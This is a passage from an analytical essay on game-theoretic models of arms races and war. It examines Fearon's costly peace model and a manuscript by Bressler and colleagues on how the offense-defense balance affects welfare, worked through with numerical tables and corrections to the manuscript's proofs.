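Changing one value at a time in the worked example shows how strongly the price of peace depends on the others.

| Change from the example | Deterrent arms level (a*) when m = 0.5 | Highest m at which peace can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| War costs more (c = 0.6) | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Conquest is worth more (μ = 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Disputed issues are worth more (γ = 0.6) | 0.11 | 0.67 |
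| States care less about the future (δ = 0.8) | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| States care more about the future (δ = 0.95) | 0.14 | 0.60 |

A modest rise in the cost of war, c, cuts the deterrent arms level by more than four-fifths and makes peace possible even when attackers have the advantage. If c rose above 0.7, even certain victory would be worse than unarmed peace, and neither state would need any arms. Because modest changes like these alter the results so much, the point at which peace breaks down in the example is a poor guide to where it would break down between two real countries.

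A greedier state also makes its rival spend more on arms. In a correction to the 2018 article, Fearon specifies that when one state values territory more, the other's arms level "tends to increase", at least when the two are competing over issues and choose their arms at the same time.

In Fearon's model, peace is harder to keep when states care more about the future, as the last two rows show. A surprise attack means giving up consumption now for a chance at a future without rivals or arms, and patient states find that trade more attractive. In many other repeated games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later for cheating. That threat has no force in Fearon's model, because a conquered state cannot punish anyone.

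### An experiment on the shadow of the future

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested this prediction on 72 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs of participants competed for a prize of 100 points per round. Each could settle or fight, which the instructions called "split" and "flip" so that talk of war would not influence the participants.

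If both settled, each got half of the 100-point prize minus a 30-point fee for the cost of arms, so each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked the winner. Fighting destroyed 30 points of the prize in the first round, so after the fee the winner earned 40 and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner took the whole prize without paying a fee, and the loser got nothing. Participants chose once per match and knew the chance that each round would be followed by another.

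Under these rules fighting pays on average if the chance of another round is greater than

destruction / (both sides' arms costs + destruction) = 30 / (60 + 30) = 1/3

The formula illustrates the costly peace argument that expensive arms make a decisive fight attractive. If the fee had been 10 instead of 30, fighting would have been worthwhile only if the chance of another round was above 0.6.

| Chance of another round | Expected points for each if both settle | Expected points for each if either fights | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
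|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Participants fought far more often when the probability that the match would continue was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was zero. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 made no clear difference overall, although the expected gain from fighting grew considerably. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that participants who dislike risk may have settled at 0.5, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of choices at 0.75 were still to settle. Just over half of the participants strictly followed the predicted pattern, choosing to fight more often at both higher probabilities than at zero. Of those who could explain afterward why a longer match favored fighting, 67 percent followed the pattern, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

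The experiment is good evidence that people respond to this incentive when experimenters create it, but much weaker evidence that governments face the same incentive. Participants did not choose their arms, so the feedback loop could not arise, and their odds were always even, so the offense-defense balance played no part. Those who lost a fight lost only a few points, while a government that loses a war of conquest ceases to exist. Civil wars offer some support from outside the laboratory. Since 1945 they have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time each side should have a fair idea of the other's strength. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the hope of lasting dominance helps explain why the fighting goes on.

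The result also depends on how much war destroys. In the experiment, as in Fearon's model, war destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) calls it more reasonable to assume that destruction grows with arms, and in its model this makes cooperation more likely. Arms then also deter war by making it more destructive even for the winner. This assumption seems closer to the truth for states with large modern arsenals, and it would make armed peace more durable than Fearon's model implies.

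### What states pay now

The world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, or about $352 per person, according to the standard estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). This was 2.5 percent of world output, up from 2.4 percent in 2024. Spending has risen for eleven years in a row and was 41 percent higher in real terms than in 2016.

The burden varies widely between countries. It was 1.7 percent of output in China, 2.6 percent in South Korea, 3.1 percent in the United States, 4.5 percent in Poland and 7.5 percent in Russia. Ukraine spent 40 percent, but it was fighting a war rather than deterring one.

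With the values in the worked example, a permanent burden of 2.5 percent lowers the value of peace by 2 percent, compared with 21 percent at the point where deterrence breaks down. Most countries today are therefore far from the kind of peace that Kant thought states would fight to escape. These figures do not show why the burden is low. Strong defenses, a high cost of war, or little appetite for conquest could each keep it down, and a shift in the offense-defense balance would raise spending much more in some of these cases than in others.

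## The model in which welfare is U-shaped

Fearon measured the welfare lost to anarchy only by what states spend on arms to keep the peace. Bressler and colleagues extend his model to include the losses from war. They work out how heavily each state arms when both know that war is coming, then add up what the winner and the loser end up with.

Bressler and colleagues develop the argument in three models. The simplest fixes each state's arms, the next lets states choose them, and the most elaborate also makes the length of a war depend on the offense-defense balance. Their October 2024 revision makes the same claims in its abstract as the 2021 version. The revision adds Napoleonic Europe and the Imjin War (Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s) as historical examples.

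### Four cases with fixed arms

In the simplest version, two states have equal arms that they cannot change, and each decides once whether to attack. If neither attacks, they live in peace and pay for the same arms forever. A state that attacks alone wins with probability m/(m + 1). If both attack, a coin flip decides which gets the attacker's role, so each has an even chance of winning.

The outcome depends on whether attacking a peaceful neighbor is better than peace, and on whether a state that expects war would rather attack or defend. That gives four cases. The table shows what one state gets in each, using the values from the worked example (γ = 0.5, δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and μ = 0.5), which make the prize of victory 13.5.

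| Case | Arms burden | m | Neither attacks | It attacks alone | Only its rival attacks | Both attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable deterrence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 7.7 | Peace |
| Security dilemma | 0.1 | 2 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 7.7 | Peace or war, depending on what each expects |
| Offensive war | 0.1 | 5 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 | Both attack |
| Rope-a-dope | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 | One attacks and the other defends |

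In stable deterrence, each state does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does. This is the only one of the four cases in which war cannot break out.

In the security dilemma, neither state wants war, because peace is worth 11.5 and even attacking by surprise is worth only 9.9 on average. But a state that expects an attack gets 7.7 by attacking too and only 5.4 by waiting. Two states that fear each other can therefore end up at war even though both know that neither would start one for gain. Fearon wrote that mutual attack is always a possible outcome, even when peace is feasible, but Bressler and colleagues show that this is true only when m is above 1.

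When m rises to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by attacking whatever its rival does, so both attack and get 7.7 instead of the 11.5 they could have had at peace.

Bressler and colleagues named the remaining case after Muhammad Ali's tactics in his 1974 fight with George Foreman, when Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman wear himself out. Each state would most like its rival to attack, because defenders have the advantage. But if the rival will not attack, it slightly prefers attacking to peace. Bressler and colleagues see similar reasoning in the German plan for Verdun in 1916, which aimed to draw the French army into counterattacks that would bring it heavy losses.

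The rope-a-dope case appears in the table only because the arms burden is 0.6. Peace then means spending more than half of all resources on arms forever, while a war ends that spending after one period. At a burden of 0.1, peace is too attractive for any state to attack when the odds favor the defender, and the example moves from stable deterrence to the security dilemma at m = 1 and to offensive war at about m = 3.7.

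Proposition 1 generalizes this pattern. When arms are fixed, peace is the only outcome if defenders have a large enough advantage, and war is the only outcome if attackers do. The exception is what Bressler and colleagues call the Pyrrhic victory condition, in which war costs so much that even certain victory is worse than peace. For unarmed states the condition is

c > γ/2 + δμ

which is where the example's threshold of 0.7 comes from. For states that already carry an arms burden of a, the cost must exceed γ/2 + δ(μ + a), because victory also frees the winner from paying for arms.

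So far the results agree with the usual view that offensive advantage is harmful.

### What happens when deterrence fails

When states can choose their arms, a stronger offense lowers their welfare even while peace lasts, because they need a higher a* to deter each other. In the example, lasting peace without arms would give the two states a total of 25, and each 0.01 added to their arms burdens reduces that total by 0.2. Their total welfare falls from 24.5 at m = 0.25 to 23.5 at m = 0.5 and 19.7 at m = 0.715, the highest value at which peace can hold.

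Just beyond that point, total welfare drops to 13.5. The fall is so large because both states now expect the attack. At m = 0.715, a state that secretly planned to attack could expect 9.8, the same as from peace, because its rival would have spent only 0.27 on arms. When no arms burden can keep the peace, both states foresee war and spend everything they have on arms. The attacker can then expect about 5.6 and the defender 7.9. Both would be better off in the armed peace they had before, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

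Of the 11.5 that the two states lose compared with lasting peace without arms:

- 2 goes on arms, since each state spends a full period's resources.
- 5 is the cost of the war.
- 4.5 disappears because the conquered country is worth only half as much to its conqueror as it was to itself.

The disputed issues do not add to the loss, because the winner gains whatever the loser gives up. Stronger offense can raise welfare in the model only by reducing arms spending or the cost of the war. It cannot recover the 4.5, which depends on μ.

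The comparison also assumes that states keep the peace whenever they can. If c is 0.6 instead of 0.5, peace is possible up to m = 1.15. At m = 1.1, an arms burden of about 0.06 is enough to keep the peace, and the two states together get 23.8. But attackers have the advantage, so each state would attack if it expected the other to, and after a war their total would be only 12.5. Bressler and colleagues use the better outcome when both are possible, which is a reasonable way to find out what states could achieve. But assuming peace leaves out the danger that most worried Jervis and Van Evera, that frightened states would fight a war neither wanted, so the comparison understates the harm from a moderate offensive advantage.

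### How much states arm for war

Suppose war is certain, one side will attack and the other will defend. The attacker chooses its arms, a, to make 1 − a + φ·m·a/(m·a + â) as large as possible. One more unit of arms costs it one unit of consumption, so it keeps arming until the extra chance of winning is worth exactly that much:

φ·m·â / (m·a + â)² = 1

The defender chooses â to make 1 − â + φ·â/(m·a + â) as large as possible, which gives

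φ·m·a / (m·a + â)² = 1

The two conditions are identical except that one has â on top where the other has a. Both can hold only if the two sides arm equally. Replacing â with a in either condition gives

a = m·φ / (1 + m)²

If the formula gives more than 1, each state spends everything it has, because the model does not allow borrowing. When m is above 1, both states attack, and neither knows which role it will get. Each then averages the two conditions, which gives the same formula.

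With equal arms, the attacker's chance of winning is p = m/(1 + m), so wartime arms equal φ·p·(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, which means m = 1. Attacking and defending are then equally effective, so a slightly larger army can easily change who wins, whereas a larger army changes little for either side when the attacker is almost certain to win.

Suppose one state adds 10 percent to its arms and then attacks a rival that has not done the same. At m = 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. At m = 10, it rises from 90.9 to 91.7 percent, and at m = 100, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At m = 100, states would therefore rather consume their resources than spend them on the army. Bressler and colleagues call such wars less total, meaning that states devote a smaller share of their resources to them.

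Extra arms also matter little when defenders have a large advantage. So when m is below 1, a stronger offense makes states arm more heavily for any war they fight, or leaves them at the limit of their resources. Wartime arms begin to fall only once m rises above 1, and at a still higher m if the prize is large.

The total welfare of two states at war is 2(1 − a) + φ, because each consumes what it did not spend on arms and exactly one of them wins the prize. The next table compares welfare under peace and war for the worked example.

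| Offensive advantage (m) | Outcome | Arms burden of each state | Total welfare of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Peace | Close to 0 | Close to 25 |
| 0.25 | Peace | 0.03 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 0.07 | 23.5 |
| 0.7 | Peace | 0.20 | 21.0 |
| 0.715 | Peace, but only just | 0.27 | 19.7 |
| From there to 11.4 | War | 1 | 13.5 |
| 25 | War | 0.50 | 14.5 |
| 100 | War | 0.13 | 15.2 |
| Without limit | War | Close to 0 | Close to 15.5 |

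Welfare does have the U-shape that Bressler and colleagues describe, but it starts to rise again only when offensive advantage is large, and it stays low even then. Lower wartime arming can add at most 2 to welfare, because that is the total the two states have available to spend in a single period. Even the highest welfare under war is below welfare under the peace with the most arms spending.

The gain also begins only when m exceeds 11.4. At that value, an attacker with the same amount of arms as its opponent would win 92 percent of the time. If Van Evera is right that conquest is almost never easier than defense, m has rarely been above 1, so lower wartime arming has had little chance to benefit anyone.

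### Patient and impatient states

The point at which wartime arms begin to fall depends mostly on how much states care about the future. The prize consists mainly of future income, so more patient states value it more and have more reason to mobilize fully. States spend everything as long as φ is at least (1 + m)²/m, although the manuscript's appendix gives a different threshold for wars in which both attack.

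Changing only δ in the example moves the starting point to about 3.7 if δ is 0.8, 26 if δ is 0.95 and 146 if δ is 0.99. If a period is one year, even a δ of 0.9 describes a fairly impatient government that would give up a tenth of a payoff to have it a year sooner.

Proposition 2 covers the extreme case in which δ approaches 1 and states become perfectly patient. The prize then grows without limit, and states at war spend everything at any value of m. Welfare falls as offense grows stronger until peace breaks down, then stays flat, so a stronger offense never benefits these states in this version of the model.

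Under Proposition 3, welfare is U-shaped if states care enough about the present to hold back some resources in war. As the balance shifts toward offense, welfare falls while peace lasts. Once war is the only outcome, welfare keeps falling as long as defenders have the advantage, then rises when attackers have it. The worked example satisfies the proposition at very high values of m, but at every value up to 11.4 it looks exactly like the case in Proposition 2.

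Bressler and colleagues suggest that the gain could be larger in practice. They hold the cost of war fixed in this version, but more heavily armed states probably do each other more damage. If so, fighting a war with half the arms would save lives and cities as well as military spending.

### Do lopsided contests draw less effort?

The claim that states arm less when one role has a large advantage resembles a familiar idea in economics. Economists often use the same kind of formula, called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, to study lobbying, lawsuits and sports. They usually argue that a much weaker competitor has little hope of winning and so makes less effort, which lets the stronger one make less effort too. Chowdhury's (2022) survey of this research lists low effort among the common results of unequal ability and reviews policies meant to offset that inequality.

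The equal spending of attacker and defender is also a familiar result. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) calls it the "homogeneity paradox", since most people would expect two competitors to make unequal efforts when the rules favor one of them. In the war model, the attacker's advantage multiplies the effect of its arms, so each unit is more powerful but the attacker needs fewer of them. These two effects cancel out at equal spending.

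Drugov and Ryvkin look beyond this formula in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* and conclude that the idea has "no robust theoretical foundation", at least in contests that take place in a single step. In one class of common models, they find that inequality can either raise or lower total effort, and in the other, the answer depends on how the researcher defines inequality. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) finds that in Tullock's formula itself, the side with the greater effort reduces the other's return from trying harder. This follows from the shape of the formula, whatever numbers go into it.

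The choice of formula matters. Suppose instead that attacking adds a fixed 20 percentage points to a state's chance of winning, and each extra unit of arms adds another fixed amount. A stronger offense would then change who is likely to win but not how much another unit of arms improves a state's chances, so it would give states no reason to spend less on arms.

This alternative fails when a state is almost certain to win, however, because its chance of winning cannot exceed 100 percent. Bressler and colleagues assume more generally that extra arms bring diminishing returns, and that an attacker with any arms at all becomes certain to win as m grows. Under those assumptions, arms must eventually lose their value whatever the formula. How soon this happens, and whether spending peaks exactly at m = 1, depend on Tullock's formula.

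Laboratory evidence is mixed. The usual argument predicts that both sides in an uneven contest will try less hard. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) found that people tried less hard against a stronger opponent but no less hard against a weaker one. They attribute this to people's dislike of disappointment.

In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues found the opposite of what the model predicts. They ran two-player Tullock contests in which the players differed in resources, ability or what they stood to win. Total effort was greatest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. A government facing a stronger attacker might likewise fight harder than its chance of winning seems to justify.

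Neither experiment closely matches the model when attackers have the advantage. The weaker players in the laboratory knew they were weaker when they chose their effort. In the model, both states plan to attack and a coin flip later decides which gets the advantage, so neither is at a disadvantage while it is arming. The states limit their arming because luck will largely decide the result. The experiments are more relevant to a war in which one side knows in advance that it will have to defend.

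### When attackers and defenders fight for different stakes

The two sides also arm equally because they compete for the same prize. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, drop the assumption of a shared prize. In their model, one side can only attack and the other can only defend, and each divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. The attacker keeps its own goods whether it wins or loses, and takes the defender's if it wins.

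Chowdhury and Topolyan find that a defender may spend more on the conflict than its attacker. Earlier studies explained such behavior by loss aversion, people's tendency to fight harder to keep something than to gain it. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, the costs of arms and the stakes can be enough to make the defender spend more, even without loss aversion.

A poor attacker facing a rich defender may put everything into arms. Suppose the attacker has 1 unit of resources, the defender has 8, and arms cost both the same. The attacker spends its whole unit on arms and the defender spends 2, so the attacker wins one time in three. The attacker could never produce as much with its unit as it might seize. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare such attackers to bandits and to hackers who live entirely off their attacks. When the attacker is this poor, the defender outspends it only if the defender's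 resources, measured by the arms they could buy, are more than three times the attacker's.

Their findings matter for the U-shape because spending in their model depends on how much each side has to lose, which the war model keeps equal. Arming in their model also destroys part of the prize, since the attacker cannot seize what the defender spends on arms. In the war model, the prize is mostly future income, which heavy arming now leaves intact, so both states have more reason to mobilize.

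Chowdhury and Topolyan apply their result to Ukraine, which spent 34 percent of its national income on its military in 2024, compared with 7.1 percent for Russia. This comparison supports their result less than it seems to, because the result concerns the amount of effort rather than the share of income. Ukraine spent $64.7 billion, less than half of Russia's $149 billion.

### Shorter wars

The most elaborate version of the model gives offensive advantage another way to help. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations. Each one ends either in a decisive victory for one side or in a stalemate, after which the armies fight another. They assume that the chance of a stalemate is

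1 / (m + 1)

so that half of all operations are indecisive when neither role has the edge. With a ten-to-one defensive advantage, ten operations in eleven end in stalemate, and with a ten-to-one offensive advantage only one in eleven does.

If every operation costs k, a war costs k for the first, plus k times the chance that there is a second, and so on. Writing s for the chance of a stalemate, the expected total is

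k + s·k + s²·k + … = k / (1 − s) = k·(m + 1) / m

A war therefore takes five operations on average when m is 0.25, two when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 10. (The manuscript's main text inverts the fraction in the formula for this cost, both where it introduces the formula and in the Pyrrhic victory condition derived from it, but the proof of Proposition 4 uses the correct version.) Stalemates delay the result but don't change either side's odds of winning, because each side's share of the decisive victories stays the same.

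The next table recalculates the worked example with k = 0.25, so that a war still costs 0.5 when m = 1. The last column repeats the fixed-cost results.

| m | Expected operations | Cost of war (c) | Outcome | Arms burden of each state | Total welfare | Total welfare if c stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | Peace | 0 | 25 | 23.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.61 | Peace | 0.02 | 24.6 | 21.0 |
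| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.56 | Peace | 0.08 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | War | 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.30 | War | 1 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 0.26 | War | 0.59 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.25 | War | 0.16 | 17.7 | 15.2 |

Welfare now starts to recover as soon as war becomes unavoidable, at about m = 0.84, rather than only after m passes 11.4. At m = 5 the states still spend everything on arms, but they fight fewer operations. This makes the U-shape far more relevant to the values of m that real armies might face.

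Proposition 4 shows that when stronger offense shortens wars, welfare is U-shaped for any level of patience, provided that operations are cheap enough for victory to be worth having. Perfectly patient states still mobilize fully, but now they too gain when the war ends sooner.

The change helps states even more when defenders have the advantage, because the prospect of a long war deters attack. At m = 0.5, the losses from a war would be 0.75, which is more than victory is worth, so the two states can disarm completely. At m = 0.8, the prospect of a longer war makes an armed peace possible, and total welfare rises from 13.5 to 23.4. The change therefore strengthens the case for strong defense, even though it also restores some welfare under strong offense.

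Most of the reduction in cost also happens at low values of m. The expected number of operations falls from eleven to two as m rises from 0.1 to 1, the point at which neither attacker nor defender has an advantage. Raising m further can at most halve the cost of war, because the expected number of operations cannot fall below one.

The result depends on the assumption that offensive advantage makes wars more decisive and therefore shorter. Bressler and colleagues take this assumption from earlier writers, including Jervis, and Glaser and Kaufmann, and their model does not explain why it should hold. Fearon treated decisiveness as separate from the offense-defense balance. If decisiveness depends mainly on other factors, such as faster transport, a change in m alone would not lower the costs of war, and Proposition 2 would again apply to patient states.

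Other details of the war matter less. Bressler and colleagues assume that whichever side attacks first remains the attacker throughout, although defenders in real wars often go on the attack later. They argue that choosing the attacker at random in later operations would reduce the benefit of striking first but not reverse the result. In the model, each state also pays for its arms only once, however long the war lasts. States that had to replace soldiers and equipment after every stalemate would gain more from a short war than the table shows.

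A harder problem is that the model holds m constant, whether the states are lightly armed or fully mobilized. In the models of invasion and cyberattack that Garfinkel and Dafoe studied, the balance shifts toward defenders once investment is high enough. Two states that put all their resources into a war might therefore lose some of the offensive advantage they had counted on, and fight a long war instead of the quick one they expected.

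## When a decisive war leaves states better off than an armed peace

Once war is certain, a stronger offense can make it less harmful to the two states. But war may still leave them worse off than the peace it replaced, as it always does in the worked example.

Bressler and colleagues claim in Proposition 5 that a large shift toward offense "can cause an absolute increase in state welfare" by replacing a costly peace with a decisive war, if winning is worth the losses from fighting. They compare this to John D. Rockefeller's price wars in the 1870s, which lost money but drove out competitors and so ended the expense of competing with them. A state that eliminates its only rival likewise no longer has to pay for deterrence.

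### What the saving on arms has to cover

At peace, two states together receive

(2 − 2a* + γ) / (1 − δ)

If they fight and each spends a_w on arms for the war, they receive

2(1 − a_w) + φ, where φ = [γ − c + δ(1 + μ)] / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns them into amounts per period. War is then better for the pair if

2(1 − δ)(1 − a_w) + γ − c + δ(1 + μ) > 2 − 2a* + γ

which simplifies to

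2a* > c + δ(1 − μ) + 2(1 − δ)a_w

On the left is what the two states save in each period by no longer deterring each other. That saving has to cover three losses:

- c is the cost of the war, spread over all periods.
- δ(1 − μ) is the value that disappears because a conquered country is worth less to its conqueror than it was to itself.
- 2(1 − δ)a_w is what both sides spend on arms for the war. They pay this only once, so it matters little to patient states.

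The value of the disputed issues, γ, drops out, and the offense-defense balance does not appear directly. The balance affects the result through a* and a_w, and also through c if a stronger offense shortens wars. If the cost of war is fixed, a stronger offense can at most bring wartime arms close to zero, and the saving must still cover c + δ(1 − μ).

States that joined by agreement would avoid all three losses and receive 25 in the example, the same as under lasting peace with no arms. Bressler and colleagues accept that this is better than conquest but think it is often impossible, because neither side can be sure the other will honor a deal to share power.

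### The manuscript's own numbers

Bressler and colleagues illustrate Proposition 5 with the values from the worked example, which make the first two losses add up to 0.95 per period. Even if wartime arms used no resources, war would be an improvement only if each state were spending more than 0.475 of its resources on deterrence. If both sides mobilized fully, the figure would be 0.575. But in this example peace cannot hold once the arms burden exceeds about 0.27, so deterrence fails well before the burden is high enough to make war better.

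Even if a stronger offense shortens wars, war still leaves the two states in this example worse off than peace. If each operation costs 0.25, peace holds until the arms burden reaches 0.21, and it is worth at least 20.9 to the two states together. War is worth at most 18 to them, however large m becomes.

The manuscript reaches the opposite conclusion because of two errors in its proof. Bressler and colleagues treat one state's payoff from war as the total for both, which halves the apparent value of war. With that error alone, war would be better only if a* were above 0.86. In the last step, they use the present value of the prize, 13.5, instead of its value per period, 1.35. This greatly overstates the value of war and produces the condition −2a* < 4.35.

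That condition holds for any arms burden, including zero, so war would be better even than lasting peace with no arms, which is the best outcome the model allows.

The manuscript contains several other errors, most of which do less harm.

| Part of the manuscript | As printed | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare in war (proof of Proposition 5) | 1 + φ/2 − a_w | 2 + φ − 2a_w | Understates the value of war by half |
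| Final condition in the same proof | −2a* < 4.35 | −2a* < −0.95 | Makes a failed example look like a success |
| When two attackers both spend everything on arms | φ ≥ 2(m + 1) | φ ≥ (m + 1)²/m | Wartime arms seem to start falling at m = 5.75 instead of 11.4 |
| Attacker's payoff when both sides spend everything | φ/(1 − 1/m) | φ/(1 + 1/m) | None on the propositions |
| How fast total welfare rises with m when both attack | φ/(1 + m)² | 2φ(m − 1)/(1 + m)³ | None on the direction when m is above 1 |
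| Whether the war constraint holds at very low m (proof of Proposition 1) | It does not | It does | None, since the proposition is correct |

The threshold for full mobilization is wrong. At m = 5.75, the manuscript's own formula for wartime arms gives 1.7, but a state has only 1 to spend. The error makes the U-shaped welfare curve seem to recover at about half the offensive advantage actually needed.

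These errors are in a manuscript that predates the October 2024 revision, which may have corrected them. Bressler and colleagues still rank an intermediate balance below strong offensive advantage in the revision's abstract. In the worked example, that ranking holds only once war has become unavoidable.

### When a conquered country keeps its full value

Proposition 5 does hold for other values. Suppose μ is 1, so a conquered country is worth as much to its conqueror as the conqueror's own country, and nothing else in the example changes. Conquest then destroys no value, so war is better than peace when a* exceeds 0.25 if wartime arms cost almost nothing, or 0.35 if both sides mobilize fully.

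The higher value of conquest also raises the prize from 13.5 to 18, which makes attack more tempting and deterrence more expensive. Peace can now hold only up to m = 0.36, and at that point each state spends 0.445 on arms. The two states together receive 16.1 from this peace but would receive between 18 and 20 from war.

The table shows total welfare when μ is 1, first with the cost of war fixed at 0.5, and then with each operation costing 0.25 and wars becoming shorter as offense grows stronger.

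| Offensive advantage (m) | Total welfare, fixed cost of war | Total welfare, shorter wars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.6 (peace) | 25.0 (peace) |
| 0.3 | 20.4 (peace) | 24.9 (peace) |
| 0.36 | 16.1 (peace, but only just) | 24.1 (peace) |
| 0.45 | 18.0 (war) | 21.5 (peace) |
| 0.492 | 18.0 (war) | 17.4 (peace, but only just) |
| 0.5 | 18.0 (war) | 15.5 (war) |
| 1 | 18.0 (war) | 18.0 (war) |
| 5 | 18.0 (war) | 20.0 (war) |
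| 100 | 19.6 (war) | 22.1 (war) |
| Without limit | Close to 20 (war) | Close to 22.5 (war) |

If the cost of war is fixed, welfare improves as soon as peace breaks down. States gain because they no longer devote nearly half of their resources to maintaining an armed peace, not because offense is strong. An attacker at that point still needs almost three times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning.

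When stronger offense shortens wars, the result is closer to what Bressler and colleagues describe. A small shift past the point where peace breaks down makes the two states worse off, because the resulting war is still long. They do better than under the old peace only if m rises above about 0.81.

In both versions, only states whose peace was already close to collapse can gain. With a fixed cost, even an unlimited offensive advantage leaves them better off only if m starts between 0.31 and 0.36. With shorter wars, the range is 0.42 to 0.49. Two states at m = 0.2 lose from any shift that brings war, because their peace is worth more than any war could be.

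War can leave even very patient states better off than an armed peace, although Bressler and colleagues say in a footnote that Proposition 5 requires states to put some weight on the present when the cost of war is fixed. As δ approaches 1, the condition for war to be better becomes 2a* > c + 1 − μ, which states can satisfy. With μ at 1, war is better if the arms burden is above 0.25, and peace holds until the burden reaches about 0.47. When peace then fails, total welfare per period rises from 1.55 to 2.

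This also contradicts Proposition 2, according to which a stronger offense never benefits perfectly patient states if the cost of war is fixed. The proof shows that a stronger offense lowers their welfare in peace and doesn't affect it in war, but it omits the switch from peace to war, which can raise welfare if conquest is valuable enough.

### How large the prize must be

A short calculation shows how valuable victory must be for war to improve on the most expensive peace that can hold. Let V be what one state would receive from lasting peace with no arms, which is (1 + γ/2)/(1 − δ), or 12.5 in the example. If a surprise attacker would put everything into arms, then at the highest m that peace can withstand, the two states together receive

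2φ − 2√(φ(φ − V))

A war in which both mobilize fully gives them φ. War is therefore better if 2√(φ(φ − V)) is greater than φ. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

φ > (4/3)V

Winning must be worth at least a third more than living in peace without arms. In the example, the prize has to exceed 16.7, so 13.5 is too little and 18 is enough.

If only the value of conquest changes, μ must be above 0.85 for a decisive war to leave states better off than an armed peace. If only the cost of war changes, c must be below 0.18 instead of 0.5. Under extreme offensive advantage, states spend almost nothing on arms for the war, which loosens these requirements, but μ must still be above 0.71 or c below 0.31. A contest success function other than Tullock's would change these thresholds.

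### Victories that are not worth winning

The only proviso in Proposition 5 is that the Pyrrhic victory condition must not hold. To derive that condition, take a state whose neighbor has no arms at all. A trivial force would conquer the neighbor for certain, so the state compares peace with a guaranteed victory. Peace is better if

(1 + γ/2) / (1 − δ) > 1 + [γ − c + δ(1 + μ)] / (1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and canceling leaves

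c > γ/2 + δμ

The right side is what the conqueror takes from its victim, which is the half of the disputed issues it did not already have, plus the conquered country from the next period on. The conqueror's own resources do not count, because it would have kept them anyway. If a state would lose more from the war than these gains are worth, it does not attack even a defenseless neighbor. Secure nuclear forces are the usual example of something that could make the losses that large.

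Under the Pyrrhic victory condition, states need no arms, so war cannot save them any arms spending and cannot improve on peace. Proposition 5 can therefore hold only if war costs less than γ/2 + δμ, but that bound is not sufficient. With μ at 0.5, the Pyrrhic victory condition begins at a cost of 0.7, while war can improve on peace only if it costs less than about 0.31. Between these costs, a state gains by conquering an unarmed neighbor, yet every war leaves the pair worse off than any peace they could have kept. The manuscript's own example, in which war costs 0.5, falls in this range.

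Proposition 5 is correct if it means only that a jump in offensive advantage can help for some values, but not if it means that a large enough jump will help whenever victory is worth having.

When a stronger offense shortens wars, the Pyrrhic victory condition also depends on m. If each operation costs 0.25 and μ is 0.5, the condition holds whenever m is below 0.56. The proviso in Proposition 5 is then best read as a limit on the cost of one operation, because no offensive advantage can make an attack worthwhile if a single operation costs more than victory is worth.

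### Wars that benefit only the attacker

States may choose wars that lower their total welfare, because an attacker counts what it takes from its victim as a gain and ignores the victim's loss. In the worked example with μ at 0.5, a state that conquers an unarmed neighbor gains 2, but the neighbor's payoff falls from 12.5 to the 1 it consumes before the war ends, so their combined payoff falls by 9.5.

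Arms do not remove the problem. Suppose m is 0.72, just past the point where peace can hold, and both states spend 0.27 on arms in the hope of peace. A state that secretly puts everything into arms and attacks can expect about 0.02 more than it would get from peace, while its victim can expect to lose 5.4. Because the model assumes that states care only about their own payoffs, the attack is rational. So a state's decision to fight is no evidence that the war will make the two states better off.

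Conversely, states can also keep a peace that is worse for them as a pair than war. When μ is 1 and m is 0.36, peace is worth about 8 to each state. A surprise attacker would have a 45 percent chance of winning and, on average, would do no better than under peace. Its victim would expect 10.5, because it would probably win the war and would never have to pay for arms again. War would leave the pair about 2.5 better off in total, but neither state has a reason to start it because each would rather be the one attacked, as in the rope-a-dope case.

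The balance also affects how the states share the gain. Just past the breaking point, defenders still have the advantage, so one state attacks and the other defends. With μ at 1 and a fixed cost of war, the attacker can expect 4.8 and the defender 13.2. Their total is higher than under the old peace, but the attacker is much worse off.

If m instead jumps above 1, both states attack and neither knows which will get the attacker's role. Each can then expect at least 9, compared with 8 from the old peace. This is the most favorable case for Proposition 5, since both governments would prefer the war before knowing its result, even though one will end up with everything and the other will cease to exist.

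### Could states keep such an expensive peace?

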